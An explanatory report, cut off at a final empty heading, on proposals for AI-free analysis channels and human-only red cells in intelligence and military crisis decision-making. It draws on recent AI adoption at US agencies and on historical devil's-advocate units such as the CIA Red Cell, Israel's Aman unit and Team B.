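# AI-Free Analysis and Human-Only Red Cells in Crisis Decision-Making

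## What is an AI-free analysis channel, and why would anyone want one?

An AI-free analysis channel is a group of analysts who produce assessments for decision-makers without using AI models. The idea is meant for intelligence and military work, where staffs now use language models to search and summarise reporting and to draft papers. Supporters want the channel so that, in a crisis, a president or commander would have at least one opinion that doesn't share the models' mistakes. A closely related proposal is the human-only red cell, a small unit that challenges the prevailing assessment, or thinks as the adversary would, without using AI models.

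Suppose satellites show a rival state's mobile missile launchers leaving their garrisons at night. Within hours, the president receives separate papers from the CIA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the regional military command, all concluding that the launchers are dispersing for an exercise. But all three staffs used the same language model to translate the intercepted orders, and the model's translation used "rehearse" for a verb that could equally mean "make ready". The three papers repeat one mistake, and the president would naturally treat their agreement as confirmation.

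The value of the agreement depends on how likely it is that at least one staff would have noticed if the launchers really were preparing to fire. That is fairly likely if the three staffs err for unrelated reasons. If all three rely on one translation, the second and third would probably have repeated the first one's conclusion, and the president has something closer to one opinion than to three. In that case the papers may still be right, but their agreement isn't much of a reason to think so.

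Teams reached this kind of false agreement long before language models, when several of them trusted the same bad informant. A shared model makes the mistake easier to make, because one model can be used for reports on every subject in every office, and three papers drafted with its help may differ enough in wording to look independent.

### The vocabulary

Two sources have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Automation bias, the tendency of a person to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can cause correlated errors. If three analysts separately doubt a translation but dismiss their doubts because the model's summary reads so smoothly, they all reach the same wrong conclusion. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) worry that articulate recommendations, complete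 with coordinates and ranked targets, invite operators to defer too much.

Intelligence services have older terms for organised disagreement. Alternative analysis deliberately develops explanations or forecasts other than the accepted one. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever he or she believes. Both terms, like "red cell", describe a task, whereas "AI-free" describes a way of working, so a red cell can use language models throughout its work, and an AI-free team can do ordinary analysis with no brief to disagree. The AI-free team may well endorse the majority view, in which case its agreement would carry some weight.

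In intelligence work, a red cell tests a judgement about the world, such as whether an adversary's launchers are preparing to fire. This differs from a red team in computing, which attacks a network to find its weaknesses or feeds an AI system hostile inputs to see how it misbehaves.

### From raw report to briefing

In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on others to observe and interpret for them, because a president can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect a missile battery in person. AI now has a place in most of the four traditional stages of this work, which *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) lists as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination.

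The intercepted order is collected when an antenna records a conversation. At the processing stage, somebody has to decide which of millions of recordings deserve attention, and software already does much of the choosing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery, explains in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its software directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in satellite pictures in near real time. For public material such as news and social media, the CIA has a platform called OSIRIS, in which language models write summaries and a chatbot answers analysts' questions.

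Much of the translation and image work relies on older, narrower kinds of AI than language models, but these raise a similar problem of shared error. An analyst who never sees the recording that the software ranked last can't correct the ranking, whichever kind of AI produced it.

At the analysis stage, a person considers the translated order alongside everything else known about the missile force and writes finished intelligence, which is an assessment for decision-makers rather than a raw report. Analysts can now use AI to search the files, find connections and draft text. An assessment is AI-assisted if a language model did any of the searching, summarising, drafting or testing behind it. This includes a paper written entirely by a model and a paper whose author used a model once to look for counterarguments.

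Intelligence used to reach decision-makers through a document and a briefer. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the imagery agency's then director, Frank Whitworth, described products that go out at the highest levels of government without human involvement, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label includes a matrix that distinguishes machine interpretation of the image from machine distribution of the product. This is good practice and helps a reader question a single product, but as Whitworth described it, nothing in the label would show a president that two products relied on the same model. The Cipher Brief article goes further, with a scenario in which a commander or ambassador queries an AI system directly in the half hour before a meeting. Elements of that arrangement already exist, and it would allow a model's output to inform a decision without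 an analyst writing a paper first.

A reader at the end of this chain sees very little of it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document". So the president can't tell from the three papers whether they agree for separate reasons. The article proposes adding AI tools to record each step of the work in a searchable log. Such a log could show that the papers relied on the same translation, if someone had time to check. Grunspan and her co-authors, who come from the CIA's digital directorate, also propose running collection, analysis and dissemination concurrently, with teams of people and AI systems exchanging information in real time. That might well be faster, but it would leave fewer hand-overs at which a separate team could take the raw material and work through it alone.

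A strike in the 2026 war with Iran shows how an early error can go uncorrected through every later stage. A Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) recounts that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The DIA apparently missed the change, and planners at Central Command, which ran the war, apparently failed to check the data they received. Defense One blames AI-supported targeting for moving faster than people could validate each step. But the error was outdated information about a building, which can occur without a language model. A human-only team using the same records would have repeated it unless someone had gone back to the imagery.

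### How far adoption has gone

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing it. This was a first only for the CIA, since Whitworth had described the imagery agency's machine-made products in 2025. Ellis's plans probably matter more than the single report. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, AI assistants will help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sourcing and reasoning). Ellis insisted that the assistants would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor reports that they are due in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects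 officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Part of a sceptical senior reviewer's job is to compare drafts with standards. If the same model helps write the judgement and then helps check it, the check may miss the draft's errors.

The armed forces have moved faster. Their main platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite, drone, signals and other data on one map, labels possible targets and lets a user choose a weapon and order a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. It also cites an army exercise series in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Savings of that size help explain commanders' enthusiasm.

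Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did inside Maven during the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Defense One thinks this misreads the system, because Maven's data-fusion and damage-assessment parts are older than any language model and Claude seems to have served as an interface connecting the other components. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command also used Claude for intelligence assessments and for simulating battle scenarios. CSIS quotes a former technology chief of the Maven programme as saying that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

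For a second opinion, assessments and judgements of intent matter more than target lists, because a leader in a crisis has to judge what the other side means to do. None of these accounts shows how much weight commanders gave to Claude's contribution to those judgements. The CSIS analysis is directly relevant to the case of the three papers, because it reports that Anthropic's models had until then powered all of Maven's language-model features. Any two staffs that used those features were therefore using the same company's models.

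That has since changed, for reasons mostly unrelated to correlated error. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his reason, which was that a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals. By October the department had stopped using Claude for intelligence analysis in Maven and moved to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Three staffs might now consult three different models,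 which helps only if those models don't have the same faults.

The episode also gives a more mundane reason to keep some people in practice without AI. A dispute over contract terms forced the Pentagon to replace a model during a war, and the replacement took months.

Official policy has pushed hard towards adoption. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave agency heads 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could get the most advanced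 models from several vendors quickly. Under assurance, AI systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable a system that the military depends on.

The public text of NSPM-11 does not require any office to keep the ability to do analysis without AI, although Trump also ordered a classified annex. The public text mentions red teams only in connection with exercises with private companies to secure AI systems. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The first complaint is a little harsh, since Trump did order the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI. But testing a model is different from checking an assessment made with it, because a model that passes every test can still mistranslate a crucial order.

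Defence and intelligence agencies have continued to expand their use of AI in the months since then. At a conference in September, a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October. The NSA is reorganising around new mission centres, including one for AI, with full operation due in January 2027 (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has dismissed the idea of waiting for a risk-free approach, saying "We have to move fast" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

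AI use varies more than the totals suggest. One official told Vincent that the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal was so limited that 20 minutes' work with a commercial model at home took four hours on government systems. Another, who wants staff to learn the tools, doesn't let them into the office with a product they haven't run through AI at least once. If many managers did the same, an agency could stop producing unassisted assessments without anyone having decided to. Outsiders may also find it harder to follow what happens next. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as its predecessor did.

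### Two claims

The case for an AI-free channel requires both of two claims to be true. The first is that human-only work fails differently from AI-assisted work. A human team could be wrong more often than the models and still be worth having, as long as it makes its mistakes on different cases. But it is far from obvious that its mistakes would differ, since the team may read the same machine-translated intercepts as everyone else and start from the same received opinion about the adversary.

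The other claim is that a leader can learn of the difference in time. A linguist who reads the original order and spots the ambiguous verb helps only if the president hears about it before deciding, and takes it seriously despite three polished papers that agree with each other. If events moved as fast as they did on the first day in Iran, there could be a few hours for this, or none.

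## What forms of human-only analysis have been proposed?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an AI-free analysis channel. American, British and Australian writers have recommended more human judgement, more dissent and closer scrutiny of AI output, but nearly all of them assume that the people doing the judging will have AI tools. Israeli writers and nuclear-policy specialists don't seem to have published such a plan either. In the best-known nuclear commitment, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment doesn't cover the analysis behind the decision, so a president could honour it while reading only AI-assisted papers.

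### Calls for dissent and human judgement

A set of recommendations published in the CIA's in-house journal in June 2026 probably comes closest to proposing human-only analysis. It would require agencies to maintain mechanisms for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis centred on human thinking. Analysts would use several models alongside human judgement, so that the tools didn't all push them towards one answer. They would also mark which parts of a paper AI had contributed and describe the prompts used. Auditors would later look for AI-derived judgements that had led to mistakes.

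The argument for these measures is that a language model influences an analysis earlier than older software did. Faster search tools gave analysts more to read, but a model also suggests how to frame the question and which explanations to consider, and it does so each time an analyst uses it. An analyst could reject every doubtful claim and still choose only among the explanations the model offered. This seems a good reason to have some people think about a crisis before they consult a model, but the recommendations don't call for that. An agency could adopt all of them and still have every analyst use AI throughout the day.

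In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar point about military command, arguing that a system that ranks options for commanders starts to shape how they see the situation before they have deliberated. They propose measures including mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and auditable decision logs. A checkpoint may stop a machine from escalating on its own, but it doesn't supply a second opinion, because the person there sees options the machine has already ranked. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, worries that platforms that reward speed gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson wants colleagues to be explicit about the analytic posture they choose, which is again a discipline for people who use the tools.

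Officials who read intelligence have asked for something slightly closer to a separate channel. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, gave 16 senior officials a fictional election-security scenario with outputs from an invented AI system. The officials questioned these outputs much harder than they would normally question intelligence, and they wouldn't take high-stakes action on AI findings alone. They were more willing to trust the findings when non-AI sources supported them.

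However, the officials asked for corroborating sources, which an analyst with an AI assistant could provide. They did not ask for a separate team. They also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Hughes and colleagues expect the demand for reassurance to fade as AI becomes familiar.

For a while some analysts worked without language models, though not as a deliberate safeguard. In early 2024 intelligence agencies were still hotly debating how quickly and thoroughly to adopt generative AI, as Brown (2024) describes in *The Incalculable Element*. Later that year SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by an American and an Australian think tank, found that managers in both countries had banned or severely limited the technology. Some distrusted it, some lacked legal guidance, and some doubted it could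 add much to a trained specialist's work.

SCSP and ASPI wanted the managers to instead build teams that deliberately combine people and machines. They also thought agencies could save effort by reducing overlapping work in the review of draft papers. An AI-free channel would bring back some of that overlap. The CIA plans to put AI assistants in all its analytic platforms, so someone would have to decide to keep a group without them.

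### Groupthink in the Taiwan workshop

Whether a human-only group is needed depends partly on how AI affects the groups that use it. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe bringing technology and regional experts together at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, to consider an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military moves and explain the likely consequences. The experts didn't defer to it. They wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts at the table.

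Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could reduce groupthink or make it worse. An assistant that challenged assumptions, attacked the group's preferred strategy or widened the list of options might break up a premature consensus. It might also weaken anchoring, the habit of fixing on the first option or estimate. But if the group thought the system nearly infallible, everyone might converge on its view. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the meeting, whom junior analysts would hesitate to contradict, particularly an hour before a deadline.

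The workshop can't show which effect is stronger, because participants were discussing a system they couldn't use. People have good reason to question an unfamiliar assistant, but a staff that has used one daily for a year and usually found it right might stop checking. A similar system now exists. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds.

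Chivvis and Kavanagh recommended training and hands-on practice with AI, and didn't suggest keeping anyone away from it. About the closest they came to arguing for a separate group was their warning that a human in the loop might not be enough to stop the AI from controlling the decision in practice.

### Four possible designs

"Human-only analysis" could mean several different arrangements. Martin's account of intelligence as delegation separates collecting information from interpreting it. In all the designs below, people take back only the interpretation, since no small team could replace the software that sorts millions of recordings. The details are illustrative, because no agency is publicly known to have written rules for any of these designs.

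| Design | Who works without AI | On what question | When others see the result | If the results differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing human-only cell | A small permanent team | A fixed list of warning questions | When the main assessment reaches the leader | The leader gets both papers and a note on what divides them |
| Judgement recorded first | Every analyst, at the start of a task | Whatever the analyst is working on | Once the analyst has locked the entry | The analyst may revise, but both versions stay on file |
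| Parallel teams | One of two matched teams | The same question for both | After both have finished | A reviewer traces the difference to the evidence |
| Exercises only | Some or all of the staff, in training | An invented or historical crisis | At the debrief | Trainers change methods or equipment |

In the launcher example, a standing cell of perhaps a dozen people, including a linguist, would have followed that missile force for months. They would listen to the original recording and write their paper without seeing the other three papers. The linguist would notice that the verb translated as "rehearse" could also mean "make ready". The president would then receive a fourth paper with a higher estimate of the chance of an attack, and a note explaining that the difference was due to the translation of that one verb.

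If the main staff chose which questions to refer to the cell, it would mostly see those the staff already had doubts about, and could miss mistakes that everybody shares. A fixed list of warning questions that the cell must answer in every crisis would avoid this. The cell should probably also sit outside the department that owns the main AI system. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to build the most capable assistants and gain influence over decisions as a result, and a cell inside such an agency would be contradicting its own employer's product.

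Maintaining a human-only red cell might be harder than setting one up. Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* that CIA director William Colby proposed a mechanism for challenging assessments after the war of October 1973, but no new office or procedure followed. The US Army removed designated red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025, according to The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*.

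Recording a judgement first is a much smaller change, intended to counter anchoring. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an AI-enriched report that predicts an imminent attack. Human analysts later find a lower risk, but the first report still influences how decision-makers see the threat. The example is hypothetical, though psychologists have documented anchoring many times.

Under this design, an analyst reads the evidence on the launchers, writes down a 40 per cent chance that they are preparing to fire, adds the main reasons and locks the entry. The model's assessment, which puts the chance at 5 per cent, appears only after that. If the analyst then drops to 10 per cent, a supervisor can see the change and ask whether it was due to new evidence from the model or only to the model's confident wording. The log of prompts that the June recommendations call for would show what the model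 contributed to the paper, but not what the analyst would have thought without it.

An hour of an analyst's time costs far less than a permanent team. But this design guards only against the model's conclusions, not its translations. An analyst who began with the translation "rehearse" would probably have written 10 per cent as a first judgement anyway. Busy people might also enter a vague guess just to unlock the screen. The president would never learn of the disagreement unless the agency sent the first judgement with the final one.

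Parallel teams are the most expensive form per question, because the agency pays for every answer twice. Over many questions, they show whether analysts working with and without AI make mistakes on the same cases, and the case for any AI-free channel depends on that. Both teams receive the same raw reports and the same deadline, and a reviewer opens their papers together. If one team estimates 5 per cent and the other 40, the reviewer shouldn't average the two. An average would hide the reason for the disagreement, such as a verb in a recording that the teams interpreted differently, which someone could resolve by replaying it.

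The comparison is only fair if the teams are equally good. If the best analysts all volunteer for the team with the better tools, the record will reflect their ability as much as the method. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for AI-enabled staffs, to find out whether AI allows staffs to be smaller. Their plan doesn't include a human-only team, but such a testbed would be a sensible place to run one alongside.

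Human-only work in exercises does not give leaders a second opinion during a real crisis. It would have helped with the launchers only if an earlier exercise had taught the staff to go back to original recordings. But in an exercise the trainers know the answer, so they can score both groups the same afternoon instead of waiting months to learn what the adversary intended. An invented crisis would give a fairer comparison than a famous one such as the 1973 war, because a language model was probably trained on a lot of text about that war and could recognise it under changed names.

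### Would a team without AI be a worse check?

All of these designs assume that people without AI are good enough to be worth consulting, but there are serious reasons to doubt this. British analytic standards require assessments to be comprehensive. Hughes and colleagues argue that not using AI breaks that standard if AI can find things that other methods can't, and one official they interviewed spoke of a risk of intelligence failure. SCSP and ASPI argue that an analyst who gathers evidence by hand is more likely to miss a key report, including one that contradicts the paper's main argument. If they are right, a human-only cell set up to provide dissent could be weak at it.

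Richards and Arrington describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were rated viable. The trial was a two-week sprint, the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Viability meant whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel, which is much easier to score than a judgement about what an adversary intends. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a human-only cell would have done on the launchers, though it does show that analysts can't assume they would keep up.

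Suppose an AI-assisted team answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a human-only team manages 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, the teams will disagree about 32 times, and the human-only team will be right in only 3.5 of those cases (5 per cent of 100 questions, times 0.7), or roughly one in nine. If the human-only team's accuracy rises to 90 per cent, it catches 4.5 of the other team's errors instead of 3.5, but the number of disagreements falls to 14, so it is right in almost a third of them. Taking good tools away from the human-only team therefore does harm mainly by adding false alarms, in which that team disagrees and is wrong. If the teams share some of their mistakes, the human-only team will be right in a smaller share of disagreements in both cases.

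Whether it is good enough for one in nine dissents to be right depends on how much work it takes to check them. If a linguist can settle a disagreement by replaying a recording for ten minutes, nine such checks are well worth doing to catch one misread attack. If the human team has only a general feeling that the adversary is bolder than the papers suggest, there is nothing specific to check, and a president who has sat through eight false alarms will probably ignore the next one. A human-only team should therefore state which piece of evidence it reads differently, and its dissent is much less useful if it can't.

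AI can also supply dissent. People interviewed by Hughes and colleagues suggested using it to red-team assessments and to attack the output of other models. A model can do this for every paper at any hour, without risking a career by contradicting a director. It may well be better than a tired colleague at finding holes in an argument. If so, a human cell that only listed objections would add little.

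An AI critic would less clearly help when the source material itself is wrong. A model told to criticize the three launcher papers might usefully suggest that the exercise was cover for a real attack. But if it worked from the same translation, it would accept "rehearse" as correct.

A simpler remedy than any of the four designs would be for an agency to require a linguist to check every machine translation on which a major judgement rests, while its analysts keep all their tools. That rule would have been enough for the launchers, but it would not help with a recording that the software ranked so low that no analyst opened it, or an explanation that nobody considered because the model hadn't listed it. Such omissions leave a linguist nothing to check. They are probably the best reason to have some people start from the raw material without a model, although a dozen people could get through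 only a tiny part of it in a crisis.

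## How have intelligence services protected independent analysis before?

Since the 1970s, intelligence services have set up separate channels for dissent, usually soon after a surprise attack or a badly wrong estimate. Their founders worried that analysts had talked each other into the same opinion. AI raises a similar problem, and the history of these channels gives a fair idea of what an AI-free team would need to last.

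### After the 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had not expected the attack, and two days earlier the American agencies had called a major war unlikely in their joint watch report. This failure led William Colby to propose a challenge mechanism at the CIA. Marchio searched the files to learn why the proposal failed, and found objections that managers would probably raise again against an AI-free cell.

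Colby's staff spent much of 1974 studying the question. The senior managers they interviewed said that deadlines left no time for a formal challenge, that a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions, and that good analysts question each other anyway. One asked what an agency could do with a devil's advocate's paper except "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it". The staff set out options ranging from an occasional outside challenger to a large new office, and observed that the options managers would accept were generally those least likely to have much effect. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who coordinated the agencies for Colby, suggested appointing a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no sign that Colby acted on this.

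Richard Shryock, who led the official studies of past failures, argued that a challenger should have different preconceptions from the analysts, have no stake in the consensus and not read all the current reporting. The challenger needn't know more than the analysts. The case for an AI-free team is similar, because the team would also give up some information in the hope of making different mistakes.

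Israel's main analytic agency, Military Intelligence (Aman), set up a devil's advocate unit after the war. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes a staff of experienced officers who were known for unconventional thinking and respected by the other analysts. They wrote papers arguing against the research division's assessments and papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of Aman and all the major decision-makers, so the research division presumably couldn't hold them up. Kuperwasser speaks well of the unit, although he ran the division it criticised until 2006.

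Aman also lets any analyst write a "different opinion" memo against his or her own department. Few do, although Kuperwasser says that senior officers don't hold the memos against the analysts who write them. He says this is because the official assessment has usually absorbed the analysts' views already. Analysts may also doubt that they can dissent without consequences, and an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

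The unit's influence has varied over time. *Intelligence Supervision* (Kobi Michael, 2024), published by the Israeli think tank INSS, reviews a history of the unit whose contributors include people who once ran it. According to that history, the unit was most effective when Aman's chief trusted its head. The history also reports that the research division often stated its arguments too vaguely, or ran several together, which left the unit with nothing definite to attack. The Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic security services, tried similar arrangements without much success.

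During the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile hit an Israeli naval ship and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* recounts that the devil's advocate had argued the opposite, based on reports that Hezbollah had Iranian surface-to-sea missiles. This was a good dissent because it was specific, it cited evidence others could check, and acting on it would have meant little more than switching on a system the ship already carried.

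### The warnings before October 2023

The unit warned again in September 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Its head sent notes on 21 and 26 September arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, while the official assessment was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. He made the same case in a speech on the 26th and at the Aman chief's weekly debate on the 27th. Both notes went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government before Hamas attacked on 7 October.

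This account comes from an Israeli television report of a letter that the officer wrote in December, when he had an obvious interest in how people would remember what happened in September. But he gave dates and named the meetings, so others could check his account. The limits of his warning matter more, because he predicted a confrontation but not an invasion. He argued from Hamas's motives, chiefly the progress of talks between Israel and Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority. A reader could accept both the prediction and the reasoning and still not know what to do on the morning of 7 October.

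A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had more specific evidence than the devil's advocate. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes an e-mail the sergeant sent to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October, warning that Hamas's attack plan was no longer "a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." If the devil's advocate had been able to support his argument with the sergeant's evidence, decision-makers would have had something definite to check.

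The unit had most of the protections that people usually recommend for dissenters, including senior staff, a direct line to the top and freedom to circulate its papers. The newspaper's account doesn't suggest that anyone who received the notes had to answer them. It is also unclear how often the unit had raised similar alarms before. A unit whose job is to argue the opposite will sometimes be right by luck, and its readers know that. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point attributes the surprise to accumulated problems among both politicians and intelligence officers. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that politicians' priorities determine whether they question a warning or ignore it. If so, a better devil's advocate might not have prevented the surprise.

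### Team B

The best-known American experiment dates back to August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the White House, asked for a rival estimate of Soviet strategic weapons. The request did not follow an intelligence failure. CIA director William Colby put the board off. It asked again in the spring of 1976, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

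In *Red Team*, a public Council on Foreign Relations discussion of his book on red teams, Micah Zenko traces the request for an outside review to hardliners in the Ford administration who didn't believe the CIA's finding that the United States was ahead in missiles and warheads. CIA Director George H. W. Bush and a committee of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board picked outside experts to form Team B, which had access to all the intelligence. Team A was the group of government analysts already updating the official estimate.

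There were three Team Bs. Those on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively with their counterparts and attracted no publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet objectives, a much broader subject than the board had first proposed. Marchio, writing in the CIA's own journal, calls its report a polemic intended to discredit Team A. Somebody promptly leaked the report, which angered Bush. Richards Heuer, a well-known writer on analytic methods, later said that the name Team A/Team B reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

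All three Team Bs had the same sponsor, and two of them did useful work, so outside competition wasn't itself the problem. The problem was probably the third team's choice of members and the question it was asked. Two groups that disagree about a missile's accuracy can check the test data, but no document is likely to settle what a government ultimately wants. An AI-free channel would face the same difficulty, because in a crisis the president mostly wants to know about intentions. The launcher example is easier than most because the disagreement about intentions there depends on one verb in a recording.

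The Pentagon repeated the mistake on a smaller scale in October 2001, when its leaders, unhappy with the agencies' work on terrorism, set up a two-person group to go through the raw reports again. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, in a passage that 911plus reproduces, identify the pair as prominent neoconservatives. People who saw the group's briefing said it was meant to demonstrate numerous connections, so its members had apparently started with their conclusion. They had plenty of access to raw intelligence, but that doesn't help much if whoever sets up a second team has already decided what it should find.

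### The CIA Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet founded the Red Cell within two days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to Zenko, it began with six or seven people, and Tenet deliberately included no terrorism experts, on the theory that experts are the least likely to imagine a sharp break with the past. But its members were mainly CIA analysts, Clement writes in a history of that period. One early co-chief had joined the agency in 1980 and worked on the President's Daily Brief, according to The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026).

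In the Council on Foreign Relations' account, Tenet told the Red Cell to "make seniors feel uncomfortable". Its papers carried a distinct stamp so that no reader would mistake them for the agency's official view. The Red Cell said, in a description Marchio quotes, that it wrote to provoke thought and not to provide an authoritative assessment. A paper of 13 March 2003, on the idea of Saddam Hussein going into exile, is numbered 107, which suggests that the Red Cell wrote about six papers a month.

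The Red Cell has lasted far longer than most such units, and Zenko says it has real influence in the intelligence agencies. Richard Haass, who was at the State Department after the attacks, doubted that influence when the two discussed the book. He thought that once a team calls itself a red team, officials can easily dismiss its members as gadflies. Zenko partly agreed, saying that readers had grown used to the Red Cell thinking differently. The CIA has tried to time the papers to the president's schedule, because the White House won't read a provocative paper about a problem it isn't currently worried about.

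A more basic limitation of the Red Cell as a model for a crisis is that its papers are meant only to provoke thought, while a president deciding whether the launchers are about to fire needs an estimate to compare with the other three. Non-experts also wouldn't catch the mistranslated verb. A unit with respected specialists, like Israel's, would be more likely to catch it.

### The Army's red-team school

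After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US commanders recognised that their plans had rested on bad assumptions, for example about how capable the Iraqi security forces were. In 2004 the US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach planners to recognise bias and test assumptions. Within a decade, many of the major commands had adopted similar methods (Gerber, 2026, *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*).

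Gerber served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans then assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking the country after the international mission ended, and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The team rightly challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad held on until the end of 2024. Because people tend to remember their successes, Gerber's account of how the planners responded is more useful than the fact that the team was right. The planners acknowledged the objections but did little with them. They had no procedure for writing a contingency plan without an order, no incentive to complicate their work and no duty to show the alternatives to the decision-maker.

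The Army withdrew the school's funding in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities, according to a Forbes report cited in *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026). No successor took over the training. Army records that Oren checked in September 2024 listed 235 red-team positions across the active force, the National Guard and the Reserve. The Army's 400-page planning manual mentions red teaming ten times.

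Gerber blames lack of time, lack of resources and dislike of being challenged. Money was only part of the problem, and $2.5 million can't have been a large part for an organisation the size of the US Army. Many commands kept red cells that imitate the enemy but dropped the teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning, which is a much less comfortable job. In another interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko points out that headquarters staff may work beside each other for up to 20 hours a day, and few people want to tell their colleagues that the plan is wrong.

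Gerber wants commands to routinely present a red team's findings to the commander, and to make planners explain in writing why they reject any of the findings. This seems to me the most useful proposal in these histories.

 It costs almost nothing, and it would have obliged somebody to answer the Israeli notes of September 2023.

### What the law and Directive 203 require

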